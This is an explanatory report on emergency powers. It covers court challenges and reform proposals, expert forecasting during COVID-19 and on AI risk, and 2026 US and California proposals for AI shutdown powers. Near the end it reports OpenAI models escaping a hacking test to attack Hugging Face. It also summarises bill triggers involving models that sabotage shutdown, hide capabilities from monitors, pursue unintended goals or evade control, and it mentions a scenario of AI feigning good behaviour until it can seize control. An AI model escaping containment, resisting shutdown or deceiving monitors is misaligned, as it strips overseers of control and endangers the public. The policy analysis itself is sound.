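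A public inquiry, which the Act requires after every use, concluded in 2023 that the government had met the Act's test, though the judge who led it said that reasonable people could disagree. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that it had not. He held that economic disruption was not the kind of threat the Act describes, and that the police had other powers that could have dealt with most of the protests. He also found that the measures breached the rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable searches. Mosley admitted that he might have supported the emergency if he had been in the cabinet room at the time. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his decision in January 2026. Mosley's ruling came almost two years after the accounts were unfrozen, so its main effect is on the next government that considers using the Act.

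### Proposals for reform

Chachko and Katerina Linos would let emergency powers do more. Their article "Emergency Powers for Good" proposes a test for measures that use a crisis to change the status quo permanently, such as the large common budget that the European Union created during the pandemic. Courts normally ask whether an emergency measure is necessary and proportionate to the danger. A lasting reform fails that test by definition, because it goes further than restoring normal life. In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos explain that they would ask instead whether the measure has broad support across parties and institutions, and whether it avoids burdening vulnerable groups, even indirectly. They would still require a time limit. President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes their test, while Trump's border wall and Biden's student debt plan fail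 it.

Schmidt and Kimbrell's *Unlawful Actions for Good*, written for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, responds to Chachko and Linos's article. Schmidt and Kimbrell argue that fear produces only temporary agreement, because people rally behind leaders and opponents keep quiet, but a permanent reform remains after that agreement fades. In their view, a democracy measures consensus by passing laws. They also object that Chachko and Linos's test for consensus can be applied to suit whoever uses it. Chachko and Linos count the rescue of the car makers as having broad support because Bush, Barack Obama and the Democratic leaders of Congress favoured it, although the Senate had voted down a rescue and many Republicans opposed one. Yet they treat Congress's refusal to pay for the border wall as decisive.

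Chachko and Linos reply that their rule on vulnerable groups guards against agreement driven by fear. The rule would apply if a frightened majority turned on a minority, but not if the majority made a mistake that harmed everyone. The car industry rescue remains a problem for them, because they concede that Congress never explicitly authorised it. In any case, their test does not cover most pandemic restrictions, because governments meant them to be temporary.

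The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end a president's emergency by a vote he could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, and since then Congress has in practice needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber to end an emergency. By Chachko's count, active national emergencies rose from 30 in 2013 to 54 by early 2026, including one concerning Iran that dates from 1979. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) criticizes presidents for trying to treat such powers as unlimited.

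Somin and Joshua Braver, of the University of Wisconsin, would limit emergency declarations to 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, unless Congress passes a new law, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Actions under IEEPA would lapse after 30 or 60 days without an extension, and courts could examine whether the "unusual and extraordinary threat" that IEEPA requires is real. In the abstract of their chapter for a Cato Institute handbook, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), they insist on both new legislation and judges who do not defer. Time limits have bipartisan support. Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, have proposed a 72-hour limit, Reason reports, and the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, has recommended 30 days.

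### Design features that recur

These laws and proposals differ most in how long an executive may act before the legislature has to agree.

| Law or proposal | Time before the legislature must approve |
|---|---|
| Paul and Wyden's bill (US, proposed) | 72 hours |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (UK) | 7 days |
| Somin and Braver (US, proposed) | 10 to 14 days |
| Pennsylvania, since 2021 | 21 days |
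| Public Health Act 1984, urgent regulations (England) | 28 days |
| Kentucky, since 2021 | 30 days |
| Brennan Center (US, proposed) | 30 days |
| Wisconsin | 60 days |
| National Emergencies Act (US, current) | No limit; the president can renew each year |

The exact length of a short emergency term matters less than what happens when it expires. If an emergency ends unless legislators vote to extend it, its supporters need a majority to continue it, whereas under the National Emergencies Act its opponents need two thirds to end it. But automatic expiry also allows a hostile or absent legislature to end a response that is still needed, and Schwab's dam is a fair example. A term of several weeks, with a requirement that legislators meet, would reduce that risk more than a three-day term.

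A defined trigger for emergency powers lets others check whether the government has met it. Mosley could rule against the Canadian government because the Emergencies Act specifies the kind of threat it requires. A Texas judge would have had much less basis for such a ruling, because almost any severe harm can count as a disaster there. But a narrow trigger can exclude dangers its drafters did not foresee, which is why legislators say they write broad ones.

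Publishing the reasons for an emergency measure makes it possible to review the measure and decide whether to renew it. Under the main human rights treaty, a government that suspends rights in an emergency must tell the other parties which rights it has suspended and why. Canada's law also requires an inquiry. New York lost in court partly because it could not explain why a large church was more dangerous than a large shop. Officials might have made a better rule if they had been required to write down their explanation beforehand.

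Court review is the slowest of these checks. New York's congregations waited weeks for a ruling and Canada's protesters waited almost two years, so judges can rarely strike down emergency measures before a short emergency ends. Their rulings matter more for long emergencies and for later uses of the same power.

Officials can also avoid the limits in a well-designed law by using another one. British ministers avoided the strict 2004 Act by relying on the 1984 Act. After Pennsylvania's emergency ended in 2021, its acting health secretary used an ordinary disease-control law to require masks in schools. The state supreme court struck the order down that December. Limits on one emergency statute therefore do little unless the legislature also checks which other laws would allow the same order.

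## How well experts forecast and handled disagreement, in the pandemic and in AI

Judges who limited emergency orders mostly ruled on who could issue them and did not decide whether the experts behind the orders had been right. Sceptics of expert-led mandates say the experts were often wrong and shut out colleagues who disagreed. Both criticisms matter for AI, where the case for emergency powers depends largely on predictions about systems that nobody has built yet.

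### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between how confident forecasters say they are and how often they turn out to be right. Forecasters who give a 70 per cent chance of rain are well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days that got that forecast, and overconfident if it rains on only four in ten. Checking this takes many forecasts, because one dry day does not prove that a 70 per cent forecast was wrong.

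The same check works for ranges. If someone gives a range for each of four unknown numbers and is 75 per cent sure of each range, about three of the four should contain the true number. If the ranges keep missing, they are too narrow. A forecaster can be well calibrated with ranges too wide to be useful, so researchers also measure how close the forecasts come to the true numbers.

### Forecasts of the pandemic

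Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, ran this test on 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 members of the public. In April 2020 they asked each person for a best guess and a 75 per cent range on four questions about the end of that year. The table gives the median guesses.

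| Question | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by 31 December 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections by the same date | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Average number of ranges, out of four, that contained the outcome | – | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

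The experts came closer than the public on every question, but they were overconfident. Only 36 per cent gave a range that included the actual number of deaths, and by early May British deaths had passed their median guess for the whole year. Recchia and colleagues recruited them through social media and asked for quick answers, so the study does not show how well SAGE's members would have done. Asking for a best guess first also tends to narrow people's ranges.

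Specialists did little better over short periods. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys of American infectious-disease modellers between February and May 2020. In mid-March, 18 of the modellers forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. Recchia and colleagues quote their combined 80 per cent range as 10,500 to 81,500; the actual count was 139,061. Their consensus forecast for deaths in 2020 was 195,000, about half the actual 379,705, though the range extended to 1.2 million and so included the actual figure.

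There is a longer record of forecasts from formal models. From April 2020 the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, run by a University of Massachusetts laboratory with the CDC, collected dozens of teams' weekly forecasts of American deaths from the disease. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks. Eighteen did better than a simple baseline that projected the latest weekly count forward, and nine did no better. Three models were so overconfident that their 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome only about a third of the time.

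The *ensemble*, a forecast that combined all the eligible models, performed best. Its error was 39 per cent lower than the baseline's, and its 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome 90 per cent of the time. Although it was seldom the most accurate forecast for a given week and state, it was rarely far off.

Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Error was about 76 per cent higher at four weeks than at one week. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error, mainly because they underestimated how far deaths could rise. A government could therefore use these models to plan next month's hospital staffing, but they were a much weaker basis for deciding in September what to close in January.

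Most experts guessed too low in the spring of 2020, so these errors do not fit the complaint that experts habitually exaggerated. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from that March, found that health workers and the public both underestimated what was coming, though health workers did so by less. But experts in the April survey put the worldwide death rate at about twice the later estimate, and most published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak were also too high.

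The Forecast Hub's models predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when deaths were falling, because they predicted changes of direction too late. An official who relied on them would tend to impose and lift restrictions late, so supporters and opponents of restrictions can both cite this record.

Practice and feedback improve forecasting. Weather forecasters, who find out every day whether they were right, are unusually well calibrated, and trained amateurs on the forecasting site Metaculus appear to have done better than disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. People also have different strengths from models. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* cites two European studies in which combined human forecasts were better than the models at predicting COVID-19 cases but worse at predicting deaths.

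### The Great Barrington Declaration

The best-known scientific dispute of the pandemic began on 4 October 2020 with the Great Barrington Declaration, a one-page statement against lockdowns. Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard signed it at a free-market think tank in Massachusetts. They wrote that the old and infirm were more than a thousand times as likely to die of COVID-19 as the young, and that lockdowns did most harm to the young and the poor. They proposed that people at low risk return to normal life at once and build up immunity through infection. Meanwhile, governments would give the vulnerable "focused protection", for example by staffing care homes with people who had already recovered and delivering groceries to pensioners. The declaration left the details to public health officials, including what to do about households where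 old and young live together.

Ten days later *The Lancet* published a reply, the John Snow Memorandum. Its signatories called the herd immunity plan "a dangerous fallacy". They argued that the vulnerable made up as much as 30 per cent of the population in some places, that nobody could isolate so many people for months, and that immunity might fade and allow repeated epidemics. They wanted restrictions until infections were low enough for testing and contact tracing to work.

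Officials were less measured in private. On 8 October Francis Collins, the director of NIH, emailed Anthony Fauci about "three fringe epidemiologists" and asked for "a quick and devastating published take down" of their premises. The email became public in December 2021. Scientists who depended on NIH grants would have had reason to hesitate before signing the declaration. In April 2021 YouTube removed a video in which the three discussed policy with Florida's governor, citing their remarks about masks for children. Macedo and Lee use this episode in *In Covid's Wake* to argue that officials treated doubters as irresponsible.

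But Gupta and her colleagues reached people in power. They met Alex Azar, the US health secretary, the day after they signed the declaration, and Scott Atlas, a White House adviser, agreed with them. Gupta had already put her case to Boris Johnson on 20 September, in a call that also included Carl Heneghan and Sweden's state epidemiologist, as well as John Edmunds, who favoured tighter restrictions. Matt Hancock answered the declaration in Parliament on 13 October, saying that infection might not produce herd immunity and that the government could not separate the old from everyone else.

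His second objection was the stronger one. The UK had about 12 million people over 65. Suppose focused protection had kept four-fifths of them from being infected, and one in twenty of the remaining fifth had caught the virus and died. About 120,000 people would still have died, roughly as many as the UK recorded by the end of March 2021 with its restrictions. To do better, focused protection had to work for nearly everyone over 65 while the virus spread freely among their carers and relatives. Sweden had banned visits to care homes, but its Corona Commission still concluded in December 2020 that the country had failed to protect older people, mainly because the virus was so widespread in the general population.

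The plan's timing was also a weakness. Several vaccines were already in large trials, so people who avoided infection for a few more months might be vaccinated before they caught the virus. Pfizer announced its results on 9 November, five weeks after the declaration.

The Great Barrington Declaration was right about other things. It called for open schools, and the evidence on learning has since strengthened that case. The John Snow Memorandum stated that there was no evidence of lasting immunity, but past infection turned out to give strong, lasting protection against severe illness. Collins conceded in 2023 that public health officials like him had attached "zero value" to the disruption of people's lives. By then, the declaration had become a sign of political allegiance, and in 2025 Bhattacharya took over Collins's old job as director of the National Institutes of Health.

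### How long it took to accept airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced on Twitter: "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." It held that the virus travelled mainly on surfaces that people touch and in droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two. It therefore advised people to keep their distance and wash their hands.

Scientists who study airborne particles thought this was wrong. Infection-control manuals classed particles larger than five microns as droplets that fall and smaller ones as aerosols that float, but a five-micron particle takes about half an hour to fall from head height in still air, and considerably larger ones can float for minutes. Epidemiological evidence also came from a choir in Washington State, where 61 members rehearsed together for two and a half hours on 10 March. One had symptoms, and 52 of the others fell ill. Droplets that fall within two metres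 could hardly have reached so many people.

Lidia Morawska, a physicist in Brisbane, and colleagues told the WHO in early April 2020 that the virus was spreading through the air, but failed to persuade it. In July she and Donald Milton, an American specialist in airborne infection, published an appeal that 239 scientists supported. The WHO then accepted that airborne spread was possible in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. The CDC posted a stronger statement in September, withdrew it three days later, saying a draft had been published in error, and acknowledged airborne spread in October. The WHO did not plainly call the virus airborne on its website until December 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist for most of the pandemic, said in 2022 that it should have done this much earlier.

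The reluctance was partly practical, because hospitals that treat a disease as airborne have to give staff close-fitting respirators, which were scarce. The WHO also relied on specialists in hospital infection, who had learned to demand strong proof of airborne spread, and it gave too little weight to physicists and engineers. Grogan's complaint that governments consulted too few disciplines therefore also applies to disciplines within science.

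The delay led to too little protection in some places and too much restriction in others. Schools and offices spent money on disinfectant and plastic screens that they could have spent on ventilation, and some cities closed playgrounds although infection outdoors was rare. Other advice was possible, since Japan's government was already warning people in March 2020 to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact.

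### Dismissed, or heard and rejected

The aerosol scientists are the clear case of a minority that officials wrongly dismissed. The Great Barrington Declaration got a hearing, and most scientists in the field rejected its main proposal for reasons that have held up. People who cite the pandemic as proof that experts silence dissent often group the two cases together.

An official in 2020 could have seen, without hindsight, that the aerosol scientists had a stronger case than the Great Barrington Declaration. The WHO had stated as fact, without evidence, that the virus was not airborne, much as officials had said that masks were ineffective. The aerosol scientists could point to outbreaks that the droplet theory explained badly, and following their advice, such as opening windows, would have done little harm even if they were wrong. The declaration asked governments to accept millions of infections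 that nobody could reverse, and it relied on a method of protecting vulnerable people that no country had made work.

Collins's email was still a serious mistake. An agency can reject a proposal without organising an attack on the people who made it, and once the public learns of the attack, the sound reasons for the rejection become harder to believe. The aerosol dispute is also poor evidence for the sceptics' view that experts always lean towards alarm, because the dissenters there wanted officials to take an additional danger seriously.

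### What forecasters expected of AI

AI experts disagree far more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe ("P(doom)") that range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy). The experts least familiar with AI safety research were the least worried. Learning about the field may make people worry, or worried people may choose to study it.

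*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10 per cent or more.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried to test such beliefs. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of danger, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants exchanged arguments and could earn money for persuading one another.

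The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. For extinction caused by AI, the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, records medians of 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, an eightfold gap. Few participants changed their minds after months of debate.

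The experts were not a random sample. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long funded work on AI risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Estimates can also depend on how a question is asked. In the institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

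By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
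| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The AI finding also rests on only four results, which are related because one unexpected advance in language models could produce all of them.

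The experts foresaw AI progress better, but the tournament does not show that they are also better at judging its dangers. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a formula that extended existing trends. People's accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

The institute's more recent panel has revised its expectations upwards. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports an April and May survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90 per cent of human professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100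 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who no longer gave the later date. The experts were very uncertain about the timing, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

The panel again seems to have underestimated AI progress on a near-term question. It forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a model from Anthropic. AI had made most of the predicted gain more than seven months before the forecast's end date.

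Predictions about AI have also erred by expecting progress too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years. Five years later, hospitals were still short of radiologists. Forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* found that, among individuals who publish their estimates, nearly all who changed them in 2025 moved AGI later, while everyone who changed them in early 2026 moved it earlier.

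Underestimating progress leaves a government without rules or staff when a capability arrives, much as Britain lacked tests in February 2020, while a false alarm leads it to restrict something harmless. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) collects false alarms, including a British prime minister's warning that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's claim in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. These show that eminent people can be certain of disasters that never come. But Mueller picked warnings that failed, and no such collection could include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would survive to compile it. The AI benchmarks show only that progress was underestimated. They don't directly measure whether the more capable systems will be catastrophic.

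### Pinker and Alexander

Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker argued publicly about that gap between capability and danger in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September, Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes AI risk seriously, challenged Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thought staged debates rewarded clever retorts and preferred bets on predictions that people could verify. He called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous".

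Pinker's main argument is that people who fear superintelligence wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, so a machine could not become omnipotent just by thinking.

Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his case doesn't depend on anything so grand. He argued that each generation of AI models has been more capable than the last, across many skills at once, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He listed times in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker had doubted that AI would improve much. In 2022 the two had discussed whether larger models would overcome their predecessors' failures at simple arithmetic.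 GPT-4 overcame them, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

Alexander has the better record on progress. His examples are weaker evidence against Pinker's point about experiments, because a machine can get a long way in mathematics without experiments. A system would need to test its ideas in the physical world to design a weapon or run a power grid, but that might only slow it down, since it could direct laboratories or persuade people to do the work.

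Alexander's argument that AI could cause extinction also requires more than faster progress. AI would have to acquire aims its makers did not intend, people would have to fail to notice or correct them, and the system would need the means to act. According to Robbins's satirical summary, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Pinker considers AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. Past benchmark scores cannot show which of them is right.

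In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), his long reply of 23 November, Pinker turned to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. Alexander and his co-writers had called 2027 the single most likely year for extremely capable AI to arrive, and Pinker noted that it was six weeks away. But they also said that their median dates were later, and the scenario places the killing of humanity in 2030. Alexander has separately put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins quotes.

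The two agree more on policy than their tone suggests. By Robbins's account, both think AI is dangerous and want it regulated, and neither wants it banned now, though Alexander would accept a permanent ban on smarter-than-human systems if research on controlling them fails. A legislator deciding whether to act at all would therefore learn little from judging which of them is right.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

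The Forecast Hub could score its models because death counts came in every week from all 50 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. A team could therefore learn within weeks that it had been overconfident. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who developed superforecasting, asks forecasters to name a measurable outcome, set a deadline and wait to see what happens. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is a problem when the outcome is everyone's death.

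Humanity's survival would also reveal little about which forecasts of extinction were accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction this century a 10 per cent chance and another gives it 1 per cent, so they give survival 90 and 99 per cent. If humanity survives, someone who began by trusting them equally should favour the second by only about 52 to 48 (0.99 ÷ 1.89 ≈ 0.52). It would take more than 30 independent centuries of survival to raise the odds to 20 to 1. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade. An estimate like his could be badly wrong without anyone ever being able to show it.

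Warnings can also change what happens. If governments restrict AI because of a forecast and no disaster follows, people will disagree about whether the restrictions prevented it or there was never any danger. Report 9's forecast of 510,000 deaths led to the same argument, but epidemiologists could compare countries that had acted differently. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested that way, because extinction would affect every country.

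Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of various sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked, and a forecaster who does well on them may deserve more trust about larger ones. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. The method assumes that small and large disasters have similar causes. That assumption would fail if an AI behaved well until it was strong enough to take control, as in *AI 2027*.

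A related problem arose in the 2022 tournament, where the most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. Most of what they expected in the next few years would therefore not show which group was right about the end of the century. The institute will score its next set of questions in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent.

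## Emergency shutdown powers proposed for AI in 2026

Legislators have had to decide what to do about AI while forecasters still disagree about its dangers. Between July and December 2026, members of Congress and officials in California proposed several versions of a *shutdown power*, which is legal authority for an official to order a company to stop training or running an AI model. The proposals concern *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. None is law. The federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

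### The events behind the proposals

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with prompts to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The models broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI datasets. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it was strengthening protections for future tests, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

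That month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The warnings intensified in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could cause human extinction. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, responded to a week of such news in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He wrote that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and that Congress had already failed once by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

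### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, so the incident probably publicised the bill more than it shaped it.

The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a "covered incident". Any of four events would qualify:

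- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

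Only the second event requires harm. A coding agent that switched off a safety restriction without permission in order to finish a task would seem to fit the fourth, even if nothing went wrong afterwards. The main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

The Secretary can use the shutdown powers only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so a forecast of catastrophe would not be enough. This is a drawback if the first incident is a disaster, but the low thresholds for sabotage and concealment partly make up for it by letting officials act on warning signs.

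It is less clear that the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Its definition excludes anything in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were in a structured test when they escaped. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, and OpenAI could answer that they were still doing what it had prompted them to do. The drafters presumably wanted to avoid punishing companies for finding bad behaviour in the laboratory, which is sensible, but the text does not deal with a test that extends beyond it.

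Read literally, the definition of a covered company could also exclude one that builds a dangerous model and uses it only internally. The company must offer the technology to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, and the model must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, could close this gap, because it would have to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

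The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for an order. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

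### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a broader bill the same day. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the bill's five original cosponsors. Most of the bill concerns published safety plans, independent audits and incident reports. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached".

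The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a company's development, release or internal use of a model. This power goes further than Lieu and Moran's bill because it clearly covers unreleased models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The trigger for an emergency shutdown is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition is limited to three ways the model could do this. It could provide help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon beyond what is publicly available.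 It could act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

The numbers are precise, but the bill doesn't say how probable a harm must be for the risk to be "material". It defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", and a risk can be present for years before any harm happens. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, that risk exists from the day the company releases it, and a Secretary could call it present without showing that anyone was about to use the model that way. The finding would then depend on expert judgement that nobody can easily check.

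The bill's procedure makes up for some of this. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. Unless there was no time, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model out of use for 135 days before the first renewal. Trahan's summary mentions no limit on the number of renewals and no vote by Congress, though Congress would receive every order and a report twice a year.

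Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it. A company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court. Lieu and Moran's bill puts no such burden on the government.

The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations, licensed by the government, to assess how the developers manage risk. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the organisations, review incident reports and advise on emergency orders. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post, describes how much work the bill would give an office it hardly describes. The office could have these legal duties without the staff to carry them out,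 a problem illustrated by the small CDC laboratory that had to produce America's first coronavirus tests.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. In December, the news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that her new version would not override stronger state laws. It would still let the government block dangerous models, but it would set no binding federal safety standards.

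### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of the confidential text, which Anthropic confirmed in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's controls.

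These thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, and Politico traced the wording to California's existing AI laws. A company that might receive a shutdown order has an interest in a high threshold, so Anthropic's support for this one is not evidence that it is set at the right level. Its support does suggest that at least one leading developer would accept some form of shutdown power. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

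### California

Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order on 18 September. It mainly sped up two new laws on independent auditors and gave experts two months to recommend changes to state law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models that an independent organisation would check regularly. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and calls from AI leaders for stricter rules. The order took effect, but it gave no official the power to shut down a model.

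On 18 November, California Governor Newsom published recommendations that would require AI companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models and would give the state "authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency". *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) does not define an emergency, name the official who would decide or specify how long an order could last.

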